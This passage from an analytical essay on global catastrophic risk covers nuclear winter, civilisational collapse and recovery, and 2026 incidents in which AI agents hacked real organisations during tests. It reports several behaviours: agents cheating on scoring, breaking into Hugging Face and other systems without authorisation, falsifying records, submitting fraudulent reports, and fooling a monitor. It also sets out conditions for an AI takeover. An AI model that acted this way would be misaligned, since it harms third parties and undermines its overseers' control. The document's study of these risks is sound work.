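The amount of soot is the most disputed part of this research. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated fires after a war with 100 weapons and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for the weather to remove it fairly quickly. Xia and her colleagues point to recent forest fires in Canada and Australia, whose smoke rose into the stratosphere as the sun heated it. This confirms that soot can rise in that way, but the fires produced at most 20,000 tonnes of it,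 250 times less than the smallest war in the study, and cities burn differently from forests.

Some of the other assumptions may overstate the famine. If countries shared food equally, people ate all the crops that livestock now eat, and households wasted nothing, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. But the calculations also understate the famine by leaving out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination, and crop damage from extra ultraviolet light.

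In *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014), the engineers David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce considered foods that people could produce with little or no sunlight if ordinary farming failed, such as mushrooms grown on dead trees, sugar made from wood and edible bacteria raised on natural gas. They concluded that, with planning and cooperation, it would be possible to feed everyone through five years without normal harvests. Florian Jehn and colleagues estimated in 2024 that seaweed farms could expand within 9 to 14 months to supply the equivalent of 45% of human food demand. Some of the seaweed would have to go to animal feed and fuel, because it contains too much iodine for people to live on.

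Xia and her colleagues doubt that people could make all these changes soon enough to help in the second year. Factories that turn wood into sugar need electricity, spare parts and trained staff, and somebody has to distribute the sugar. More than 700 million people were undernourished in 2020, even though the world was producing more than enough food for everyone. Emergency foods are a good reason to think that a nuclear winter would not starve all of humanity, but a much weaker reason to think that billions would survive.

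### From collapse to extinction

Luisa Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, asked what would happen to the survivors. By collapse she means that nearly all of the world's critical systems, including industrial farming, power, water, transport and government, stop working at once for more than six months. She considered three cases:

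- If half of humanity died but buildings and the climate were unharmed, extinction within about a generation would be "exceedingly unlikely".
- If 90% died and the survivors faced ruined infrastructure and a nuclear winter, it would be "very unlikely".
- If 99.99% died, leaving 800,000 people in similar conditions, it would be "fairly unlikely".

Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. After the largest war in Xia's study, Australia and other countries could still feed 1.4 billion people, about 17,000 times the higher figure.

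Rodriguez gives several reasons for her optimism. The survivors would inherit food, tools and other goods, which might sustain a smaller population for one to ten years while people learned to farm. Between 1 and 2 billion people already grow most of their own food. A group of 100 to 1,000 people might be enough to repopulate the Earth, and even a smaller group might survive. As a counterexample, she discusses the Franklin expedition. All of its members, more than 100 people, died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had lived for centuries. The explorers were fit and well supplied but did not know how to hunt as the Inuit did. Survivors of a collapse could face the same problem, though many would be on land they knew.

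She also offers a calculation. If there are n separate groups of survivors, and each has a probability q of dying out, then:

chance of extinction = q^n

Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all 800 die out is 0.99 to the power of 800, or about one in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same 99% risk for each, the chance would be 45%, but Rodriguez finds it hard to believe that such large groups would nearly always die out. Sotos uses the same arithmetic, but here having many independent groups makes it likely that at least one will survive.

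Her calculation, like his, depends heavily on the groups' fates being independent. If there is a 10% chance of something that kills every group, such as a climate in which nobody can grow food, extinction is at least 10% likely however many groups there are. Rodriguez says her calculation understates the danger if the groups' fates are linked, but she argues that the links would be weak, since a drought in one region does not starve people in another. She is less sure whether groups might avoid each other for fear of infection and become too small to last.

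All of this is one researcher's judgment, and she calls it a first step. She may have spent more time on this question than anyone else, according to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, but she lists only 5 to 10 hours of work for one of the main parts. Her conclusion for the milder cases is still fairly convincing, because she would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands for it to fail, but the 99.99% case leaves much less room for error.

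### When the barriers fail together

Rodriguez left second catastrophes out of her estimates. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that two global catastrophes in quick succession might cause extinction even if neither would alone. They compare this with the deadliest accident in aviation history, the 1977 collision of two airliners on a runway in Tenerife. A terrorist bomb had closed another airport, and the planes diverted to Tenerife were too crowded to use the normal route to the runway, so the bomb had indirectly disabled a safety measure there.

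In 2013, Seth Baum, Timothy Maher and Jacob Haqq-Misra described a possible double catastrophe. In their scenario, governments cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, and must keep spraying for as long as greenhouse gas levels stay high. A war or pandemic then causes a collapse, and the spraying stops. The particles fall out within a few years, so the survivors face rapid warming when they are least able to adapt.

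Because g and e are conditional probabilities, the three-stage formula already allows for cases like these. People make mistakes when they fill it in with figures from normal times. Suppose that each of three barriers fails in 10% of cases. If they fail independently, all three fail in one case in 1,000. Suppose instead that the world is in turmoil 5% of the time and that each barrier then has a 90% chance of failing. In calmer times each has about a 6% chance, which keeps the average at 10%. All three then fail in 3.7% of cases, 37 times as often as before. Testing the barriers one at a time would not reveal the difference.

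Modern economies have many shared weaknesses of this kind. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals in many countries. Otherwise unconnected organisations failed on the same day because they had all installed the update. Most of the computers were working again within about a week, which supports the optimists, but the technicians who repaired them still had electricity, telephones and food.

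David Manheim developed this worry into the fragile world hypothesis in 2020, suggesting that civilisation might collapse even without Bostrom's black ball. Competition rewards companies for cutting spare capacity, and each new technology depends on others, so civilisation may become more fragile as it advances. Eventually a shock that an earlier society would have survived could bring it down. Manheim sets out conditions under which this would happen and argues, without claiming proof, that they may hold.

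A good objection is that connections also protect people. When a harvest fails in one country, traders can bring food from another, and famines have become much rarer as economies have become more complex. Manheim can answer that trade may prevent many small disasters while making a very large one worse. Xia's study gives some idea of how much people depend on trade. If international food trade had stopped in 2010, with no war and normal harvests, about 5% of people, or some 350 million, could not have had enough to eat. That is half the threshold for a global catastrophe.

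Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas made a related criticism in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018), that researchers paid too much attention to dramatic hazards and too little to the ordinary weaknesses that decide how much harm a hazard does. The potato blight of the 1840s, for example, ruined crops in Belgium, the Netherlands and Prussia as well as in Ireland, but about a million people died in Ireland, far more than anywhere else. The Irish poor depended almost entirely on potatoes, and the government did too little to help them. Similarly, a moderate accident might do enormous damage to a world that had become poor, divided or dependent on a few suppliers.

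### Could the survivors rebuild?

Vinge's Wheel of Time, in which civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers, assumes that people can always rebuild. History gives mixed support for this. *Our society lacks good self-preservation mechanisms*, an essay on an online forum, points out that most past civilisations collapsed and argues that Western society should expect the same unless it builds a better system for protecting itself. Some readers replied that the end of a civilisation is not the end of humanity, and they are clearly right, since people went on living in Italy after the western Roman Empire fell.

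Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge, studied hundreds of past societies for his book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) and found that collapse often left ordinary people better off. They no longer paid taxes to a distant ruler, and skeletons suggest that people grew taller after Rome fell. Kemp expects a modern collapse to be harsher. Earlier collapses were regional, and the people fighting over what was left had no nuclear weapons. Most families could also return to farming, whereas people who now depend on supermarkets and power stations would suffer much more.

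In a chapter of the book by Beard and colleagues, Sabin Roman reviews models in which societies weaken from within, for example through growing inequality. He argues that even when a war or drought triggers a collapse, it does not fully explain it, because the society was already vulnerable. If so, survivors who rebuilt the same institutions might repeat the same failure.

A lack of raw materials may also hinder recovery. *Civilisation Resilience* asks whether people could rebuild industry without easy access to fossil fuels, minerals and chemicals. The first industrial revolution ran on coal close to the surface, and miners have since used up much of it. But large surface mines still hold a lot of coal, and Brazilian companies still smelt some of their iron with charcoal. Survivors would find refined metal in every ruined city, so they would need far less ore. They would also know that engines,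 vaccines and electricity are possible, and would probably have books explaining how to make them. Nobody has shown that these advantages would be enough, but they make a permanent return to farming by hand look unlikely.

A slow recovery would not in itself be very dangerous. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put the risk of natural extinction at no more than one in 87,000 a year, based on humanity's pre-industrial past. Even at that rate, 1,000 years of rebuilding would add an extinction risk of just over 1%. The survivors of a nuclear war might face worse odds, since they would start with fewer people and a damaged climate, and some of the old weapons might still work.

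Survival would not guarantee a good outcome, however, because a population could recover its numbers and technology under a permanent tyranny. Rodriguez also left such outcomes out of her estimates.

### An adversary that adapts

An intelligent enemy could pursue survivors, unlike soot or faulty software. In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the team of three, described the study in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. They then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

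Nuclear weapons would probably not end civilisation. Even if an AI launched every warhead in the world, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. Ordinary global warming would not end civilisation either, because people could move towards the poles.

The team considered a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. A single germ that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but a combination of germs could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. An AI would then have to deal with the communities that had isolated themselves. The team also found that some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make everywhere on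 Earth too hot for people to live. An AI would have to organise the production of this gas without inspectors noticing.

The team concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it met four conditions. It would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the necessary weapons or factories, persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and keep going after the people who maintained its machines were dead.

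Vermeer says that none of these scenarios could happen by accident, which supports the view that ordinary errors are very unlikely to end the species. But he also thinks somebody might create an AI with all four capabilities without meaning to. So the study does not rule out extinction through human error, but it suggests that the error would have to create something that would kill people deliberately.

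The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI in control of the world would not need a single decisive plan. It could make some people kill others, or trick a small group into building weapons, and it could take as long as it needed.

Rodriguez's formula shows how much it matters whether an attacker has time to attack again. With 800 groups and a 99% chance of killing each, one attack has only about a one in 3,000 chance of killing everyone. About eight groups would normally survive. If the attacker can find those groups and attack again with the same success, each of the original groups has a one in 10,000 chance of surviving both attacks, and the chance of extinction rises to 92%. But the remaining groups would probably be the best hidden. If the second attack had a 50% chance of killing each of them, the chance of extinction would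 be about 2%.

The Observatory's argument is convincing about what an AI could do after taking control, but it assumes that the AI succeeds in taking control, which is the hardest step. People would still have armies, power switches and the ability to cooperate while the AI was trying to do this. RAND's four requirements mostly concern this earlier period, when the AI would have to hide its plans and depend on human help.

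Safeguards that work well against accidents may work badly against an opponent. An engineer who installs two alarms expects them to fail at different times, but an attacker looks for a way to disable both. Stuxnet, a computer program that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, changed the machines' speed and played recordings of normal readings to the operators. A machine and its monitor would rarely fail together by chance, but here somebody had arranged it, so adding another monitor of the same type would not have helped.

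Defenders can adapt as well. They can use safeguards that work in different ways, keep some of them off computer networks and change their plans in secret. A community with its own food and no link to the outside is useful against a virus and might also be difficult for an AI to reach. But defenders can't test their plans against a more intelligent opponent until one exists, so the record of accidents is weak evidence of how well those plans would work.

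For errors that create no such opponent, the robustness argument should lower an estimate of extinction far more than an estimate of mass death. The largest war Xia modelled would leave many thousands of times more people than the species needs to continue, but it would kill more than six times the number that defines a global catastrophe. Recovery from the Black Death and the world wars does not show that famine on that scale is unlikely once the missiles have been launched.

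## Could a mistake in building AI be the catastrophe?

Most accidents would leave enough people and working machinery for civilisation to recover, but an accident that created a capable AI opponent might not. The people best placed to cause such an accident are those trying to build superintelligence for good ends. They decide what to reward a system for, which computers to connect it to and when to believe its test results, and they can get any of these wrong. The same laboratory, or even the same machine, might produce both a great medical advance and a disaster.

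### Wrong aims, careless tests and misplaced trust

Developers can give an AI system the wrong aims. They train modern systems partly by reinforcement learning, in which software scores each attempt at a task and the system becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The score is only a stand-in for what the developers want, so a system can score well without doing what they intended, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a well-known example, in which an AI playing a boat-racing game learned to hit the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race.

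Developers can also test or release a system carelessly. Somebody might leave a test computer connected to the internet, or switch off a safeguard for one purpose without noticing that this switches it off for others too. Even a system with acceptable aims could then do harm.

People can also give an incompetent system too much responsibility. In *Fear Humans, Not Artificial Intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Bradley Love (2016) imagined that the United States had put an AI in charge of its nuclear weapons during the Cold War. A reactor melts down, the power grid fails, and the AI infers that a Soviet attack is under way. The president orders it to stand down, but his voice is shaking, so the AI concludes that he is speaking under duress and launches the missiles. A more secure test computer would not have prevented this, because the mistake was putting the AI in charge of the weapons.

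### Dennett's clueless machines

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett considered misplaced trust in machines a more pressing danger than superintelligence. He compared the Singularity to an urban legend, because it has a thrilling punchline and is just scientifically plausible enough to be believed. He thought people were about to hand control of civilisation to machines that could not think, and that they could do so without any further breakthroughs.

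Dennett argues that every step towards this outcome is sensible. It makes sense to do long sums with a calculator, which is faster than working on paper and almost never wrong. If a machine diagnoses illnesses better than any doctor, patients are entitled to its diagnosis, and a doctor who overrules it risks a lawsuit. Control can therefore pass to machines without anyone making a reckless decision.

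Dennett saw no harm in this as long as people understood the machines' limits and kept up their own skills, but he doubted that they would do either. People have credited software with understanding since Eliza, a very simple early chatbot, and they lose skills they don't use. He thought society had come to depend so heavily on the internet that the panic after a crash could destroy society within days. He concluded that the real danger was "clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence".

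This argument is good on probability, since misplaced trust requires no new science and is already common, but it is weaker on severity. A bad diagnostic program harms the patients it is used on, and a clueless machine could cause a global catastrophe only if people gave it authority over something like nuclear weapons or the food supply. Dennett gives no evidence that an internet crash would destroy society in days, and people coped with the much smaller CrowdStrike failure of 2024.

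His description of the machines is also out of date. He called them mindless and expected the harm to come from authority that people had granted them. In 2026 the main problem was AI systems that took access without permission and were skilled enough to break into well-defended companies.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that works through a task by itself over many steps. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

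Many of the agents' tasks were impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Agents stuck on those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control, examined the records at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had shared more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

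The agents attacked Hugging Face because they hoped to find clues there about the scoring software, which they mistakenly expected to check how they had obtained their answers. They had already worked out the answers they needed, and OpenAI's version of the software made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. An employee of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things". Some agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical, while others noted that it was probably unauthorised and carried on.

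People at OpenAI had several chances to prevent it. According to the company's technical report, a team noticed the message board and forbidden internet use in late May, but the leaders who handled a related incident in July did not understand what was happening. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and OpenAI says on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Agents then overloaded an internal service until it failed on 4 July. Engineers repaired it, the tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

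OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning and warns of dangerous plans, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The training was also at fault, because agents had in some cases earned rewards after cheating, which made them more likely to cheat again.

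The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied some internal data and four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI's own research network, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products. Hugging Face caught the intruders first and announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced the attack to the agents on 20 July, eight weeks after its own team saw the first signs.

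OpenAI then shut down the family of models mainly responsible. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. It now requires software to monitor the reasoning of its most capable models during this kind of training and testing. If staff receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the work.

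### Misconfigured tests at Anthropic

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. On 30 July 2026, it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into three real organisations across six of the runs, or about one run in 23,500.

A misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside partner that built the tests left the internet connection on. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access and that everything was a simulation. Nobody checked the connection properly before the tests began or watched closely enough while they ran. The earliest incident, in April, went unnoticed for about three months. The office of US Rep. Casar complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's account suggested its own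 systems would ever have caught the incidents.

In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained passwords and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package on a public software registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into the company's systems. A third model broke into another company's application but stopped when it concluded the target was real.

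Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with Claude's aims. It changed its mind in September, after rerunning Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with edited evidence. Stronger signs that the targets were real made little difference, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The third model may have stopped by luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

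Anthropic believes none of this would have happened without the open internet connection. But what first looked like carelessness was partly a failure of aims, and closing the connection would have hidden that problem without solving it.

Anthropic has some evidence about where such behaviour comes from. During a freeze of about a month that began in April, it found problems in more than 10% of its training exercises, including some that rewarded cheating. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed exercises as false alarms. Anthropic then deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises in which cheating was possible. In simulations, that model attacked other companies' systems and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. None of the ordinary models tested in the same cybersecurity simulations behaved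 as badly. The experiment shows that faulty rewards can produce such behaviour, but because the bad training was unusually concentrated, it doesn't show how much they contributed to the real incidents.

Anthropic paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models by outside groups, and briefly paused its own tests. It also stopped the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks, making it the second of the leading developers to pause some training (Nolan, 2026). It has since added software that blocks escape attempts. Before each test, its partners must now confirm that internet access is off and should check that the task is possible.

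### More errors, and slow discovery

Meta later said that its models had also hacked real systems during testing, Axios reported. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that a small Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, which the police website marked as spam. It also describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real person into accepting malicious software. This time the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. In September, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of unauthorised behaviour.

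By October OpenAI had listed 19 incidents. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, which relays reporting by Fortune, describes four from June. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website after the site refused it access. In another, an agent spent a stranger's cryptocurrency after reasoning that the money was probably abandoned.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Inc. Russia, the suit alleges at least 80 incidents, including some involving Australian government websites. The state claims OpenAI knew of the danger and did not isolate its experiments well enough. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and says every large developer faces the same risks. It has begun to give outside researchers access to unreleased models and training data, though it can still withhold some material.

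An older error at Anthropic bore more directly on weapons that could kill many people. The company runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. For eleven months, a setting intended only for internal use turned the filters off for about 50,000 outside contractors, who had 133 million exchanges with the models. The same setting turned off the records that would have revealed the gap, which made this a common-mode failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic later used an AI to search the conversations, and that staff read 92 of those it flagged and found no clearly concerning misuse.

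| Error | Began | Developer found or fixed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 9 days |
| An OpenAI agent spends a stranger's cryptocurrency | 26 June 2026 | September 2026 | Over 2 months |
| Claude models break into three organisations | April 2026 (earliest case) | 24 July 2026 | About 3 months |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 attacks outside systems | January 2026 | August 2026 | About 7 months |
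| Biological filters are off for contractors | May 2025 | April 2026 | 11 months |

These delays are worrying because a barrier against escalation works only if somebody knows there is something to stop. Brzezinski had minutes to learn that the 1979 alarm was false, and he did so in time. The developers made most of their discoveries after the agents had finished, so the agents' limited aims, not anyone's response, had kept the damage small.

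### When machines check machines

The incidents also give Dennett some support, because developers increasingly rely on AI to supervise AI. In the hospital case, the model grading the agent's work did not consistently notice the unauthorised access. On 6 October, a model assigned to check test results tried to submit fraudulent reports about them. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning persuaded the monitor that everything was simulated.

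Even the independent investigators relied on one of the models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues could not have read all the agents' records in six days, so they asked GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the analysis. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They thought a competent person with enough time would have done better. Dennett described a very similar process, in which careful people delegate to a machine they do not fully trust because otherwise the work would not get done.

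### From a break-in to a global catastrophe

Nobody is known to have died in any of these incidents. The victims could change their passwords and rebuild their servers, and the developers could switch off the models and delay new ones. Anthropic later widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no further break-ins as serious as the four it had disclosed. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, its newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time instead of 80%.

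The pessimist can reply that these companies were not careless. Before the summer, Anthropic had moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and expanded its monitoring of training and of the agents its staff used. It still overlooked tests run by outside partners. Sagan found a similar pattern in the nuclear archives, where people fixed one weakness and the next error came from another.

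The absence of serious harm is also limited evidence of safety. Suppose all 80 incidents alleged by California happened, and each had the same independent chance of becoming a global catastrophe. Eighty incidents without a catastrophe would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a chance above about 3.7% per incident. The true chance was surely far lower, because the agents had no obvious means of killing large numbers of people. But that reason applies to the systems and connections of 2026, and it would no longer hold if either changed enough.

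For a similar error to kill more than 10% of humanity, the system would need access to something that could kill that many people, such as an engineered virus, nuclear weapons or the power and food systems of several continents. Computer access would not be enough unless it led to one of these.

People would also have to be unable to stop it in time. OpenAI could end the July attack because the agents ran on its own computers, but it could not have done so if a model had copied itself to machines nobody could identify. Or, as Dennett's argument suggests, hospitals and power companies might depend on a system so heavily that switching it off would kill many people.

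Finally, the system would probably need an aim that outlasted its task and kept it going against human resistance. The RAND study reached a similar conclusion, that extinction would require an AI to pursue it deliberately. The July agents were pursuing a better score, and their activity declined as their runs ended. They did experiment with falsifying their own records. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, but these were small tests, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the scoring software rather than people. Mythos 5 did try to deceive a person, though still in pursuit of a test result.

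An AI in charge of nuclear weapons, like the one Love imagined, could cause a catastrophe through a single wrong inference. It would need no such aim and no ability to escape, because people would already have given it the weapons and the authority to use them. This is the shortest route from an ordinary error to a global catastrophe, but also the easiest to block, because governments can refuse to give a machine that power.

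AI developers have described a catastrophe as possible but have not called it likely. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It said its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it had raised the rating to allow for uncertainty. It also corrected its February rating to "low", partly because the gap in its biological filters led it to think there were probably others. According to The Next Web, senior staff disagreed about whether to raise the rating. Neither label corresponds to a number, so "low" could mean one in a hundred or one in a million, a range too wide to compare with surveys of AI researchers.

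OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and says that today's models could cause loss-of-control incidents, but its technical report also calls the attack an "outlier scenario", caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. That description is hard to accept because more than a fifth of the test's tasks had never been solved, OpenAI wanted its models to be persistent, and agents had been leaving each other messages since May. The combination was almost certain to occur once OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at the same time.

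## How likely is a beneficial Singularity?

If AI developers avoid such mistakes, or catch them in time, superintelligence could still leave people much better off. For that to happen by a given date, no other catastrophe must come first, superintelligence must arrive, and the result must be good. The probability is the product of three chances:

chance of a beneficial Singularity = chance that no other catastrophe comes first × chance that superintelligence then arrives in time × chance that the result is good

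Each chance in the formula assumes that the earlier steps have gone well. The earlier made-up example gave a 30% chance of a good Singularity, 15% of a bad one, 20% of another catastrophe first and 35% of neither. The chance of avoiding an earlier catastrophe is therefore 80%. Superintelligence arrives in 45 of those 80 cases, or 56%, and the result is good in 30 of those 45, or 67%. Multiplying 80%, 56% and 67% gives the original 30%.

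People can easily be too hopeful if they look at the steps separately. Someone who gives each of the three steps a 70% chance should put only a 34% chance on the whole. However, the formula leaves out the case in which people recover from a catastrophe and still reach a good Singularity before the same date.

### Chalmers's argument and its defeaters

The philosopher David Chalmers gave a careful argument that superintelligence will arrive in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He wrote "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as a human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which he took to be at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. In outline, he argued:

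- There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
- If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
- So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

Evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so Chalmers thought engineers could probably produce it too. If they use a method they can keep improving, a more intelligent machine should follow. That machine could then design a better one, as in Vinge's account. Not every method would allow this, since someone who copied a human brain into a computer would not automatically know how to make a more intelligent one.

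A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings. Chalmers mentioned disasters, disinclination (people or machines might not want to go on) and active prevention. Disasters lower the formula's term for the chance that no other catastrophe comes first. Disinclination and prevention lower the chance that the Singularity arrives, but they aren't necessarily bad, since people might have good reasons to stop.

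He also discussed obstacles that would make a premise false, such as diminishing returns. If each generation of machines designs one that is 10% more capable, capability grows 117-fold after 50 generations. But if the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and continue to halve, capability never rises more than about 21% above where it started. Whether the gains would stay constant or shrink is an empirical question that philosophy can't settle.

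Evidence could refute Chalmers's conclusion despite its qualifier "absent defeaters". If superintelligence failed to appear because of diminishing returns, he would be wrong, since he does not count diminishing returns as a defeater. The timescale is a more serious limitation. By "before long" he meant within centuries, so his argument could succeed without making superintelligence likely by 2100. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but put its chance before 2100 at somewhat more than one half.

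Chalmers's argument also gives no reason to expect a good result. He listed the end of poverty and disease among the possible benefits and the end of the human race among the possible dangers, and treated the choice between them as a separate problem.

### When might superintelligence arrive?

Forecasts made since the end of 2024 differ by more than 70 years, largely because they are about different things.

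| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What has to exist | Estimated date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that rapidly improves AI (an "intelligence explosion") | 2027 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | A "weakly general" system that passes several language, exam and video-game tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | A general system that passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
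| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AI able to do over 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy | 2033 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines that could take over every occupation | 2098 |

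The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the group's latest update, whose title includes the prediction that the explosion will probably happen "in 2027 After All". But in January 2026, two of the group's forecasters gave wide ranges for the arrival of superintelligence, 2027 to 2195 and 2028 to 2165, and each left a 10% chance that it would come even later.

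Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from the public. Its estimates depend on particular tests, so a system could pass them all and still be far from superintelligence.

The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. The 2050 date assumes that this happens, so the chance by 2050 is about 40%. The superforecasters' corresponding date was 2047. The experts were forecasting a later vote by the panel, and such a forecast is easy to mistake for the probability of the event itself. A comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, describes how the Institute corrected this mistake in another result. It had reported a 23% probability of a rapid-progress scenario, but the average expert had predicted that 23% of panellists would later say this scenario most closely matched the state of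 AI.

The two estimates by AI researchers come from the same survey, which AI Impacts, a research project in California, has run four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 wave. The estimates in that wave were about 70 years apart, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. The researchers don't know what causes the gap, but they told people to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" only for the question about tasks. The answer to that question therefore gives the chance of arrival if no catastrophe comes first, which is what the formula requires.

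Other details of wording also affect the forecasts. In 2023, some researchers were asked for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others were asked for the chance by fixed years, and their combined answers put the 50% point 34 years away. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that analysts have to choose how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves.

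Most of these forecasts concern human-level AI. In 2023, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people in all professions two years after reaching human level, and a 60% chance after 30 years. If human-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, these answers imply at least a 30% chance of superintelligence by 2077. The calculation is rough because it combines different people's answers, but it shows how much the step from human-level AI to superintelligence can affect the forecast.

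Many specialists doubt that current methods will produce general AI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, said in September 2026 that large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed claims that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached general intelligence. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 475 members of an AI association, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. In an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, 52% said that a fundamental discovery was needed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Yet 22% said that general AI already existed, and only 4% that it was impossible. Doubts about language models are a reason to expect general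 AI later, but they are weak evidence about whether somebody will find a better method by 2100.

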